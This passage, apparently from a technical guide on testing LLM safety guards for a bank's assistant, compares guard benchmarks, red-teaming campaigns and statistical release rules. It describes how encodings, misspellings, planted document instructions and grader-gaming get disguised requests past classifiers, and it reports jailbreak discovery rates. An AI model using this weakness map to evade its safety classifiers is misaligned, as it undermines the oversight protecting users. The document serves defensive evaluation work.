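| Llama Guard 3 8B | 43% → 38% | 2% → 8% | 0.61 → 0.72 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 38% → 16% | 7% → 24% | 0.49 → 0.78 |

Qwen3Guard produced more false positives and more false negatives on altered text, yet its F1 rose by nine points. The score rose because 43% of the altered prompts are harmful, compared with 7.5% of the undisguised ones. Someone who read only the F1 scores would wrongly conclude that odd spelling helps the guard.

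Llama Guard 4 caught more attacks after the changes, but it also flagged more than three times as many benign requests. This suggests that it partly treats strange text as unsafe, regardless of what the text asks for.

HiveTraceGuard-Pro's 13% false positive rate on altered text is an average across eight kinds of change. The wrong keyboard layout has the highest rate, 26.2%, even though the training data contained examples of it with both labels. Three of the other changes (all capitals, all lower case and informal rewriting) did not appear in training, yet had lower rates. Adding training examples therefore does not always remove a weak spot.

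Wu and colleagues compared eighteen guards on ten attack strategies and found that ciphers and other encodings lowered scores the most.

| Guard | All prompts | Encoded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4 | 43.5 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard 20B | 87.0 | 15.2 |
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 60.5 | 47.3 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 49.4 | 47.3 |

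PolyGuard has the best overall score of the eighteen guards, but it fails almost completely on encoded text, which the overall score doesn't show. WildGuard caught no encoded attacks.

The two versions of ShieldGemma have identical scores on encoded prompts, in English and in Chinese. They probably flagged every prompt. If so, a program that blocks everything would score 47.3, and only four of the eighteen guards did better.

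A score of 47.3 for flagging everything also implies that only about 31% of the encoded prompts are labelled unsafe. That share is surprisingly low, because S-Eval, the source of these prompts, applies its attack strategies to harmful requests. The labels come from a majority vote of three language models, which may have failed to decode some prompts or classified them as harmless. A guard that correctly decoded and flagged such a prompt would then get a false positive. PolyGuard is still weak on encoded prompts, since it caught at most 8% of those labelled unsafe.

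### Larger guards that miss more

Harsh and colleagues found that the two largest of their fourteen guards were among the three with the lowest recall. This table compares them with the guard that had the highest recall and with EthicalEye, a small toxicity classifier.

| Category | Qwen Guard (4B) | Llama Guard 4 (12B) | GPT-OSS Safeguard (20B) | EthicalEye (0.27B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 81.5% | 61.3% | 41.6% |
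| Violence | 98.0% | 80.7% | 36.5% | 18.6% |
| Hate speech | 89.2% | 32.8% | 34.1% | 48.3% |
| Sexual content | 89.1% | 29.7% | 26.8% | 77.5% |
| Health misinformation | 82.2% | 57.4% | 22.0% | 21.5% |
| Harassment | 77.8% | 18.6% | 22.9% | 89.5% |
| Profanity | 76.3% | 12.1% | 8.6% | 92.3% |
| Threats | 72.6% | 20.5% | 11.4% | 44.2% |
| All | 84.0% | 33.3% | 24.9% | 60.3% |

EthicalEye's pooled recall is nearly twice Llama Guard 4's, but it misses four in five violent prompts, while Llama Guard 4 misses one in five. EthicalEye's pooled recall is high because it catches harassment and profanity, which are common in this benchmark.

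The paper's statistics don't support the inverse relation it describes between size and performance. The correlation between the logarithm of a guard's size and its recall is weakly positive (0.21), and with only fourteen guards it could easily be chance (p = 0.48). Size is therefore a poor basis for choosing between developers, but it may still help when choosing between guards in one developer's family. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the larger version of a guard never had a lower F1 on prompts than the smaller one, though the two versions of YuFeng-XGuard were practically equal.

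Much of the large guards' low recall depends on how the prompts were labelled. About 73% of the unsafe prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, which labels prompts by an automatic toxicity score. That score averages the toxicity of the prompt and of the text that followed it, while the guards apparently classified only the prompt. Llama Guard 4 caught 22.0% of the unsafe prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. It caught 63.1% of those from BeaverTails, which people labelled, and over 92% of those from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two sets of openly harmful requests.

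Harsh and colleagues suggest that Llama Guard 4 detects attacks by matching keywords, because it misses 18.9% of attacks in explicit categories and 83.0% in implicit ones. But 83.0% is also the average miss rate for harassment, threats and profanity, and a guard that matched keywords should catch profanity easily. A likelier reason for the high miss rate is that Meta did not include swearing among the hazards it trained the guard to detect.

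GPT-OSS Safeguard performed very differently in the two tests. It caught 24.9% of the unsafe prompts here, but its F1 of 87.0 in the other comparison means it caught more than three-quarters of the unsafe prompts there. This guard applies whatever policy the tester writes, so its results may depend on the policy's wording as well as the prompts. Doubtful toxicity labels don't explain all of its misses, since it also caught only 36.3% of the BeaverTails prompts, compared with 94.8% for Qwen Guard.

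### Faults in running the test

A guard can get a low score because the tester used the wrong template, the fixed text that surrounds the user's prompt and asks for a verdict. To measure this effect, Young had five guards classify all 1,445 prompts with each of seven templates, which included several guards' own formats and a minimal generic one. Young measured stability as the difference between a guard's highest and lowest accuracy. An operator with one guard can do a smaller version by comparing the developers' documented template with the one in the test program.

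General-purpose models are especially sensitive to the wording of the instruction. One of Fomin's wordings named hidden instructions as the attack to look for. It produced 23.5% recall on those attacks, about twice that of the lowest-recall wording, with fewer false positives on benign prompts (0.5%). By contrast, when Lin and colleagues asked the original Llama Guard to write an analysis before its verdict, without any new training, recall on disguised attacks fell only slightly, from 51.3% to 48.7%.

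Verdicts that the program cannot read are another source of error. Fomin dropped a fifth wording, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, because the model ran out of space before reaching a verdict. That wording's recall would have been zero if the program had counted every unreadable reply as "safe".

Leaving out unreadable replies can raise a score instead. Harsh and colleagues report a recall of 51.1% and a miss rate of 39.0% for GuardReasoner, a guard that normally writes out its reasoning. The two figures should add up to 100%, and both can be correct only if about a fifth of the unsafe prompts had no usable verdict and were left out of the recall calculation. If an application let those prompts through, recall would be about 41%. If it blocked them, recall would be about 61%.

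Small categories produce extreme scores by chance. The self-harm category in the fourteen-guard comparison has 173 prompts, so the best guard's lead over Qwen Guard (99.4% to 97.7%) amounts to three prompts. In Young's ten-prompt categories, each prompt changes the score by ten percentage points.

### Diagnosing a low score

Suppose the bank's guard catches only 20 of the 50 prompts in which an uploaded document contains an instruction to reveal another customer's data. The checks below start with those that could make the later ones pointless.

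1. **Labels.** Reviewers who don't know the verdicts reread all 50 prompts, including the 20 that the guard caught. They confirm that each one breaks the bank's policy and that the instruction survived when someone put it into the document. If the guard's own policy doesn't cover such requests, the misses still count for the bank, but the remedy may be a different guard or, where the guard accepts one, a different policy text.
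2. **Parsing.** The tester reads the guard's raw output for the misses and compares the template with the documented one. For this cell, the tester also checks that the whole document reached the guard, because a guard that reads 512 tokens may never have received the instruction.
3. **Count.** With 20 of 50, the 95% interval runs from 28% to 54%, far below the required 90%. But if all 50 documents use the same wrapper, the result says little about other planted instructions, and the bank needs new wrappers before it draws a conclusion.
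4. **Threshold.** The tester looks at the scores of the 30 missed prompts and of harmless documents on the same subject. If most of the misses score just below the threshold and the harmless documents score much lower, a lower threshold for documents may be enough. If the two groups overlap, it won't be.
5. **Training coverage.** The tester compares the cell with its neighbours in the grid. If the guard catches the same requests when a user types them, it probably lacks examples of planted instructions. If it misses those too, it probably lacks examples of requests for customers' data, and adding more documents to the training data would address the wrong problem.

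## Red-teaming with attackers who adapt to the guard

The prompts in the bank's test file were all written before the guard was tested on any of them. In real use, a fraudster whose prompt is blocked will change it and try again. Testers call a person or program that does this an adaptive attacker. Recall on a fixed file is a poor guide to how long a guard will keep blocking an adaptive attacker.

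If every attempt has the same chance of getting through, whatever happened before, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − rᵏ

where r is the guard's recall. At 99% recall, an attacker has an even chance after 69 attempts and a 90% chance after 230, which a script can send in minutes. Real attempts aren't independent, though. Someone who keeps sending small variants of a blocked prompt does worse than the formula predicts, and someone who works out from the refusals what triggers the guard does better. After the first success, the attacker can reuse the wording that worked or publish it. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that adaptive attacks had defeated defences that did well on fixed test sets.

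OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes both a fixed test and an adaptive one, run on the main model without the classifiers that protect it in production. The tests therefore measure the model's own refusals, but a tester could use the same methods on a guard. The fixed test uses prompts that attacker programs wrote to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do worse on it than Astra. In the adaptive test, the attackers hold a conversation with the model and change their strategy after each answer. When they get n attempts, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

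A high refusal rate can look much weaker when scored this way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyberattack jailbreaks, up from 59% for its predecessor. If each new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once in eight tries.

### Getting past the guard and getting harmful help

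An attack that gets past the guard succeeds only if the main model then gives harmful help. Suppose the bank's red team makes 1,000 attempts. The guard flags 900, and of the other 100, the main model refuses 60, gives useless answers to 30 and gives harmful help on 10. The guard missed 10% of the attempts, but only 1% succeeded against the whole system. The bank needs both numbers, because the second could rise when the bank changes the main model.

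Some of the 900 flagged prompts would have failed even without a guard. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports a test that was repeated with different safeguards, using a random tenth of the queries from the company's first large red-teaming programme.

| Safeguards | Queries that drew out harmful detail |
|---|---|
| None, not even safety training | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
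| Safety training and an input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, an input and an output classifier | 0.5% |

About 84% of these queries got no harmful detail even from a model without safety training, probably because red-teamers had changed the meaning of the question to get past the safeguards. A guard's recall on all the queries would therefore partly measure how it treats prompts that could do no harm. To correct for this, the bank can replay flagged prompts on a restricted-access, unguarded copy of its assistant and also report recall on the attacks that work there.

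The input classifier prevented about six in seven of the remaining successes, and the output classifier then cut the rest by three-quarters. Some harm is much easier to see in the reply than in the prompt, so even a better-trained input guard can't be expected to catch all of it. A classifier that sees only the reply can also miss harm, because some replies look harmless without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt first and then keeps scoring the conversation as the model writes its reply.

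An attacker who disguises a request may also get a less reliable answer. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49% under two attack methods that disguise both the request and the reply. The gap between the two results suggests that other methods may reduce accuracy less.

### Planning a campaign

A campaign needs a goal that the red team can clearly reach or fail to reach. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines for developers, recommends setting this goal in advance. If the real goal would be dangerous to pursue, the team can attempt a substitute that is at least as easy, because failure at a harder one would be weak evidence that the real goal is out of reach. The bank could put invented customers into a test copy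 of its system and ask the team to make the assistant disclose one of these customers' records. For fraud, its investigators could list requests that real fraudsters would need answered.

The choice of requests greatly affects the result. In Anthropic's first programme, more than 30 reports contained a harmful answer to the easiest of ten questions, but only four contained one to the hardest.

Next, the bank decides who attacks and what access they get. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises giving the red team at least as much information as a real attacker would have, and recording anything withheld. If real attackers would have more time or expertise than the red team, the organiser can compensate by giving the team extra access or splitting the task into easier parts. The organiser should also consider waiving terms of service and legal liability for the team, since an honest red-teamer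 will otherwise break the rules customers agree to. The bank's own guard developers know the system best but have a reason to want it to pass, so some of the team should come from outside. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to its first programme, told them how the system was built, and estimates that 183 actively took part.

Feedback determines how fast attackers can learn. A bank customer sees a refusal, and perhaps how quickly it came, but not the guard's score. In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public demonstration in which an automatic grader told participants whether an answer contained enough harmful detail. A real attacker would have to find that out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the week, whereas in production it could have investigated users who kept triggering them. Both choices made the attackers' job easier, which is reasonable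 in a stress test, but results from campaigns with different feedback aren't comparable.

The budget should limit time or attempts, and the payments should reward the attacks the organiser most wants to find. Anthropic's first programme offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the attack got the model to answer, and paid out $95,000 in total. An answer qualified once it had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so red-teamers had no financial reason to look for attacks that produced more detailed answers. In later campaigns the company raised the maximum to $35,000, added 5% for each answer with at least three-quarters of the detail, and cut the rewards for attacks that got few questions answered. The bank could pay for time and add a bonus for each distinct method, because a bonus for every successful prompt would encourage red-teamers to submit hundreds of copies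 of one attack.

The criterion for a successful attack has to match the harm. Anthropic looks mainly for universal jailbreaks, meaning strategies that work on the vast majority of questions in a field, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice needs reliable help with most of them. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, they would get all ten answers only 0.6% of the time. The bank can't use this criterion for customer data, because disclosing a single record does harm.

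Red-teamers will also attack the criterion itself. The strongest reports in Anthropic's first programme mostly exploited the grader, either by rewording questions until they looked innocent or by getting very long answers that scored points through volume. Graders also make mistakes. During the public demonstration, the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% for one question. Anthropic later found that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. A person should therefore read every answer that decides a result.

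The log should contain every attempt, including the failures, with the time, the red-teamer, the guard's version, score and verdict, the model's reply and the grade. The log also helps to estimate effort. Anthropic divides time into short blocks and counts every block in which a person used the system, so activity in 30 five-minute blocks counts as two and a half hours. This misses time spent thinking away from the keyboard. In the first programme, the company calibrated its estimate against surveys of red-teamers' self-reported hours and arrived at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

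Someone then has to sort the findings by cause. One report in that programme seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag. The bank would have to fix such a fault urgently, but retraining the guard wouldn't help. Other findings will turn out to be grader errors, requests that the policy allows, or duplicates of a known method. The organiser should merge the duplicates but count how many people found the method independently, since that is a clue to how easy it is to find.

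Before the campaign starts, the bank assigns each red-teamer's work to either training or testing, as Anthropic did for its probes. Successful attacks from the training group can go into the next version's training data. OpenAI also keeps jailbreaks from earlier rounds as regression tests, which check that fixed weaknesses stay fixed, and runs new red-teaming alongside them. Passing a regression test is no evidence about attacks nobody has found yet. The British AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* therefore recommends regular reassessment after release, and asks developers to have third parties gather or review the evidence.

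### Four systems and eight questions

Cunningham and colleagues ran campaigns of this kind against four versions of Anthropic's safeguards. Participants had to find one strategy that produced detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team had a model without safeguards answer each question and used language models to turn its answers into a list of key points. A language-model grader then checked how many of those points appeared in a red-teamer's answer. An answer counted as harmful if it got at least half the unguarded model's score. The team called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it produced harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

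The first system had separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply, and the other three judged the two together, so none of the four results measures the recall of an input guard alone.

A fair comparison also requires the systems to be about equally strict. The prototype in Anthropic's first programme resisted every attempt at a universal jailbreak, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The team set the thresholds for the first two systems here so that each system refused 0.1% of WildChat. In the third, a two-stage cascade, the second stage would have flagged 0.1% of WildChat if used alone. For the fourth, a cascade that starts with a probe, the paper gives the refusal rate on live traffic instead of a matched WildChat threshold.

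| System | High-risk findings | Red-team queries | Findings per 1,000 queries | 95% interval | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 | 0.050% |

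The discovery rate fell by almost three-quarters between the first system and the last. Greater strictness probably doesn't explain the fall, because the first system refused the most live traffic.

The intervals are not from the paper and assume that every query has the same small chance of producing a finding (a Poisson model). They overlap so much that the counts alone don't establish an improvement. At the first system's measured rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 findings on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. If the production system's rate stayed at 0.005, its interval would fall entirely below the first system's only after roughly 1.6 million queries.

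The three systems that judge prompt and reply together had a combined eight findings in 993,000 queries, while the separate classifiers had 13 in 695,000. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur a little under 5% of the time. This is some evidence for judging prompt and reply together, but it combines three different systems and assumes that the campaigns were otherwise alike.

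The campaigns differed in more than the guard. Before the third, the team replaced four of the eight questions, changed the bounties and gave participants sample questions with their grading lists. Better guidance and a higher top prize should have led to more findings. Lower rewards for less universal attacks may have led to fewer, because participants had less reason to report an attack that answered six questions, even though it still counted as high-risk. The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The first two campaigns are the cleanest pair to compare because both came before the changes to questions and bounties. But they produced only 15 findings between them, and a difference this large in favour of the exchange classifier would arise by chance about one time in four.

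The number of queries is also an uneven measure of effort. The production system received 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or 114 an hour, so scripts probably sent many of them. A red-teamer who sends ten times as many queries for each idea lowers the discovery rate even if the guard is no better. Queries from one person are also correlated, like variants of one seed, so the intervals should be wider still.

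Even the number of participants depends on who is counted. In the four campaigns, the team counted queries only from users whose refusal rate was above 5%, to exclude people using the free access for something else. For the public demonstration, Anthropic counted the 339 people who had passed at least one question, and who spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. All 13,960 users together spent more than 10,000 hours.

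### Time to the first success

Another way to compare guards is by how long they take to break. The production system had only one high-risk finding, which took 30 hours, longer than the fastest against any of the other three systems. The first system had thirteen, and the fastest of thirteen is likely to be faster than a single one, even if both systems are equally hard to break. Cunningham and colleagues use the discovery rate as their main measure because times like these depend more heavily on how much red-teaming each system received.

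The systems rank differently by average time to develop an attack. Four attacks on the first system got harmful answers to all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours, according to the red-teamers. The exchange classifier had one such attack, which took 100 hours. The five high-risk attacks on the two-stage cascade averaged 33 hours. By this measure, the exchange classifier looks stronger than the production system, even though it had a higher discovery rate.

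These times all exclude red-teamers who gave up. Someone who stops after 40 hours without success has shown that the attack would have taken them longer than 40 hours, which statisticians call a censored observation. The simplest way to include these people is to divide the total hours everyone spent by the number of findings. For the production system, that gives one finding per 1,736 hours, far more than the 30 hours its finder reported. The estimate is very rough because it rests on a single finding, and its 95% interval runs from about 310 to 69,000 hours.

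The result also depends on who is attacking. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that made the model behind the two-stage cascade answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The length of the test and the prizes on offer probably matter too. In the public demonstration, Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day. No participant passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

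Government testers also use effort as a measure. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference, for some kinds of request, in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* uses effort to link red-teaming to risk. Testers estimate how much work it takes to evade each safeguard, combine the estimates, and use the result to model how many attackers would be deterred.

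The bank could make a rough version of that calculation. Thirty hours of skilled work would deter a fraudster who expects to gain a few hundred pounds, but probably not one who can use the same method on thousands of customers or sell it. If the method becomes public, the next attacker needs only minutes. The bank therefore also needs to know how quickly it can notice and block a new attack. It can measure this by having a red-teamer use a new method on the live system without warning the people who monitor it.

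## Comparing versions of a guard and deciding on release

After a red-team campaign, the bank's developers add some of the successful attacks to the training data and train a new version of the guard. The new version will probably catch those attacks, but the bank still has to find out whether it catches more of the attacks it wasn't trained on and whether it blocks more customers.

### Running both versions under the same conditions

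For each new version, the bank follows the same routine:

1. It freezes the test prompts, the label mapping (which of a dataset's labels count as attacks), the threshold rule and the test program.
2. It checks the new training data for overlap with the test file and removes overlapping prompts for both versions.
3. It runs the old and new versions on every remaining prompt.
4. It compares them category by category, separately for attacks and benign prompts.
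5. It applies a release rule that it wrote before seeing the results.

Mozilla.ai's library any-guardrail enforces the first step. According to its documentation page *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, the library records each score's dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and test program, and ranks two scores together only if all five match. It shows a missing score as a dash, never as zero, and can mark a guard that was trained on the test data.

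Red Hat's article *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) compares two guards on one fixed benchmark of prompt injections and jailbreaks. A set of text patterns caught 16.5% of the attacks and flagged 3.3% of the benign prompts, while a small classifier caught 82.3% and flagged 2.3%. The classifier did better on both measures, so speed was the only reason to choose the patterns (a median of 14 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 45 for the classifier). Two versions of one guard usually differ far less, so small differences in test conditions matter when comparing them.

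The two test programs that Oblakov and colleagues used gave different results for the same guard on 6,355 disguised requests. One program counted 475 false alarms and 354 misses, and the other counted 500 and 339. Someone who tested the old version with the first program and the new version with the second would conclude that retraining had improved recall but caused more false alarms, even if the guard's behavior had not changed.

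Results can also change when the program stays the same. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran an unmodified language model several times, once with identical settings and the other times on different hardware or software. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of its answers switched between right and wrong because tiny rounding errors added up. These errors have less chance to add up in a guard that outputs one word, but its decision can still flip on a prompt that scores close to the threshold. Running the old version twice shows how many flips to expect from rounding errors alone.

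The bank should fix the rule for setting the threshold, such as flagging 0.1% of benign development traffic, and recalculate the threshold for each version, because a score of 0.9 may mean something different after retraining. A probe's scores can shift even when only the main model is updated. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines probes that keep their old threshold after such an update, and counts one as damaged if its false positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. A halved false positive rate can mean that the probe now lets more attacks through.

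### Counting the prompts on which the versions disagree

Suppose the bank runs both versions on 200 attack prompts from one category.

| | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 146 | 4 | 150 |
| Old version misses | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Recall rises from 75% to 80% on the same 200 prompts. The two versions gave the same verdict on 182 of them, so only the other 18 provide evidence about which version is better. The intervals for the two rates overlap widely, and a test that treated the rates as coming from separate sets of prompts would give a p-value of about 0.23, but that test doesn't account for the shared prompts.

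*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has handy names for the other 18. The 14 prompts that only the new version gets right are fixes, and the four that only the old version gets right are breaks. With f fixes, b breaks and n prompts, the change in recall is

(f − b) / n = (14 − 4) / 200 = 5 points

If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 18 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 4:

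p = 2 × (1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3,060) / 2¹⁸ = 0.031

The numbers in brackets are the ways to get zero, one, two, three or four breaks in 18 tosses. The factor of 2 covers an equally uneven split in the other direction. A tester who only wants to detect a decline can leave out this factor, as Kübler and colleagues do, but has to decide this in advance.

The p-value does not give the size of the improvement. An approximate 95% interval for the gain runs from 1 to 9 points.

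The test also assumes that the disagreements are independent. If the 14 fixes come from two seed prompts with seven variants each, the new version has improved on only two requests, and the p-value is far too small. The tester can instead run the test on the seeds, counting each one as a single fix or break according to the majority of its variants.

The same method works for false alarms. A benign prompt that only the old version flags counts as a fix, and one that only the new version flags counts as a break.

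### Testing twenty categories at once

If the bank tests 20 categories and the new version is no better or worse in any of them, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below the usual limit of 0.05 can be as high as 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the limit by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. The p-value of 0.031 would usually count as significant, but it is well above this stricter limit. With 18 disagreements, the split would have to be at least 16 to 2 to meet it.

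Young used the same correction for ten guards. They form 45 pairs, so he required a p-value below 0.0011.

Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 20, the next with 0.05 / 19 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. It wouldn't help here, because 0.031 could pass only if all 19 other categories had passed before it.

The new version may still be better in this category. If the same pattern held over 400 prompts, with 28 fixes and eight breaks, the p-value would be 0.0012, low enough to pass. The bank could also write new prompts for this category alone and test both versions on those. A single test planned in advance needs no correction for the other 19 categories.

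Kübler and colleagues describe three ways to combine the categories into one decision. Their pooled test adds up all the fixes and all the breaks, and works best if the new version is slightly worse everywhere. Their max-drop test looks for a decline in a single category. It computes

z = (b − f) / √(b + f)

for each category and takes the largest value. A program then replaces every disagreement with a coin toss, repeats this many times, and counts how often the largest z is at least as high as the real one. The number of categories needs no further correction, because every simulated run includes all of them.

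The third test, Fisher's method, multiplies the p-values from all the categories and checks whether the product is smaller than would usually occur by chance. It is a compromise between the other two tests.

The tests can give different results. For one compressed version of the language model Llama-3.1 8B, the max-drop test (p = 0.014) and Fisher's method (p = 0.013) detected a significant decline over six benchmarks, but the pooled test did not (p = 0.21). Kübler and colleagues checked 17 altered models or set-ups, so one result like this could be due to chance. It is still a reason to run more than one of the tests.

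### Floors, ceilings and averages

Suppose the bank requires a minimum recall in each category and runs both versions on its 850 attack prompts. The lower end of the new version's 95% interval for recall must meet that minimum.

| Category | Old version | New version | Lower limit | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 184 of 200 | 190 of 200 | 91% | 90% |
| Money laundering | 158 of 175 | 166 of 175 | 91% | 85% |
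| Other customers' data | 205 of 225 | 214 of 225 | 91% | 90% |
| Self-harm | 138 of 150 | 121 of 150 | 74% | 85% |
| Weapons and violence | 91 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 89% | 85% |
| Total | 776 of 850 | 786 of 850 | | |

Pooled recall rises from 91.3% to 92.5%, and the unweighted mean of the five categories rises too. A rule based on either average would release the new version, although it misses 29 of 150 self-harm prompts, compared with 12 before. Different weights wouldn't solve this, because with any average enough gains on fraud can make up for losses on self-harm. The customers who ask about self-harm get nothing from better fraud detection. (These limits treat all prompts as independent. Correcting for shared seeds would lower them, and fraud would probably fail too.)

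A rule that blocks only statistically significant declines is too weak to replace the floors. In a category of 100 prompts, the new version could miss eight attacks that the old one caught and catch no new ones. The one-sided p-value would be 0.0039, above the 0.0025 threshold for 20 categories, so the rule would allow the release despite an eight-point drop in recall. A developer could also make this rule easier to pass by testing fewer prompts, whereas doing so makes a floor on the lower limit harder to pass.

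Ceilings on false positives work the same way, but with the upper limit of the interval. The bank needs one for ordinary traffic and one for the look-alikes in each category. The ceiling has to be somewhat higher than the rate the threshold was set to produce. If the guard flags ten of 10,000 ordinary messages, exactly the intended 0.1%, the upper limit is 0.18%, so the guard would fail with a ceiling of 0.1% but pass with one of 0.2%.

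When there are many floors, a good version can fail one by bad luck. If each of 20 independent checks wrongly rejected an acceptable version 5% of the time, that version would pass all 20 only 36% of the time. One solution is to add a third outcome between release and rejection. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) proposes this for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Its gate estimates the probability that a new version is at least three points worse than the old one, then promotes the version, sends it to a person for review or blocks it. In simulations with 200 test items, this probability averaged 64% for versions that were worse and 25% for versions that hadn't changed. The more lenient of two settings still promoted a worse version 30% to 44% of the time. The bank could send a category to review if its measured recall is above the floor but the lower limit is below it. The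 reviewers would then write more prompts for that category, since rerunning the old ones adds no information.

The bank should write down all these limits before the developers start work on the new version. Otherwise, someone who has seen 74% for self-harm may argue that 70% was always enough. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) recommends this order, and also recommends writing each rule as code that returns pass or fail.

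### HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training rounds

Oblakov and colleagues used a rule of this kind after they had a version of HiveTraceGuard-Pro ready for release. They tried six more rounds of added training data and compared each new version with the existing guard on the same held-out prompts, where a significant decline could rule the new version out.

None of the six versions replaced the existing guard. Versions that caught more disguised attacks often flagged more disguised harmless requests too, and those that raised fewer false alarms often missed more attacks. Averaging the weights of several trained versions didn't help. The team also considered training on labels from a much larger model, but that model flagged 82.7% of a set of harmless requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout, while their guard flagged 25.3%.

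One round, aimed at over-blocking, reduced false alarms from 26.2% to 22.2% on prompts typed in the wrong keyboard layout and from about 61% to 20% on the hard OR-Bench subset. But the share of disguised attacks the guard missed rose from 9.7% to 11.6%, a significant increase even after Holm's correction (p < 0.01), so the team rejected the version.

Their rule required this decision, but another operator might reasonably have chosen differently. The rejected version missed about a fifth more disguised attacks but raised two-thirds fewer false alarms on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A service for medical students that sees few disguised attacks would probably have preferred it. A no-regression rule uses the old version's balance between misses and false alarms as the standard, so a poor balance can persist indefinitely. Limits on misses and false alarms based on the operator's needs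 allow more useful trade-offs.

All six rounds used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so Oblakov and colleagues can't tell whether the trade-off comes from the training data or from the limits of such a small model.

Training also involves chance, so the same recipe can produce a better or worse guard the next time. A paired test of two trained guards doesn't measure this variation. Over three runs of the released recipe, F1 on disguised requests had a standard deviation of 0.011. The released guard scored 0.852 and its predecessor 0.849. This difference is smaller than the standard deviation, so it is not evidence that the new recipe was better.

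### The keyboard-layout repair

The predecessor and the released guard have nearly identical F1 scores, but their error rates differ greatly. On requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout, the predecessor missed about 21 of 345 attacks (6.1%) and flagged about 161 of 450 harmless requests (35.8%). After the team rebalanced the disguised training examples, the released guard missed about 43 attacks (12.5%) and flagged about 118 harmless requests (26.2%).

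An earlier build missed 67.5% of these attacks, before the team aligned the letter conversion in the training examples with the one in the test. The test used to measure how the guard handled a version of the disguise it hadn't seen. Because the guard has since trained on the same conversion, with different requests, the test now measures how well it learned that conversion. The 12.5% miss rate is therefore weak evidence of how the guard would handle the next unfamiliar disguise. Three other kinds of change in the test are still absent from training, so results on them are better evidence. The guard missed 4.6% of attacks in all lower case, 7.0% in all capitals and 30.7% of those rewritten informally.

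The repair may not have prepared the guard any better for what real users type. The test program leaves five Russian letters unchanged, while the old training program turned them into punctuation marks. On a standard Russian keyboard, those letters share keys with punctuation, so the old training examples were probably closer to what a person types by mistake. When training and test data differ, the developers should find out which is closer to real traffic before they change either. The bank could check this with a few dozen user messages from its logs.

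### How a test set wears out

Even if no test prompt enters the training data, a test becomes less reliable each time the developers use it to make a decision. Suppose they produce 20 versions, all with a true recall of 90%, and measure each on the same 200 prompts. If the versions made independent errors, the highest score would average about 94%. The gap is smaller in practice because versions of one guard tend to miss the same prompts, but the highest score still overstates the true recall.

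The effect is larger when each decision builds on the last. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this with random data. Each example had 10,000 random numbers and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. The training and holdout sets had 10,000 examples each. They kept only the numbers that were correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%.

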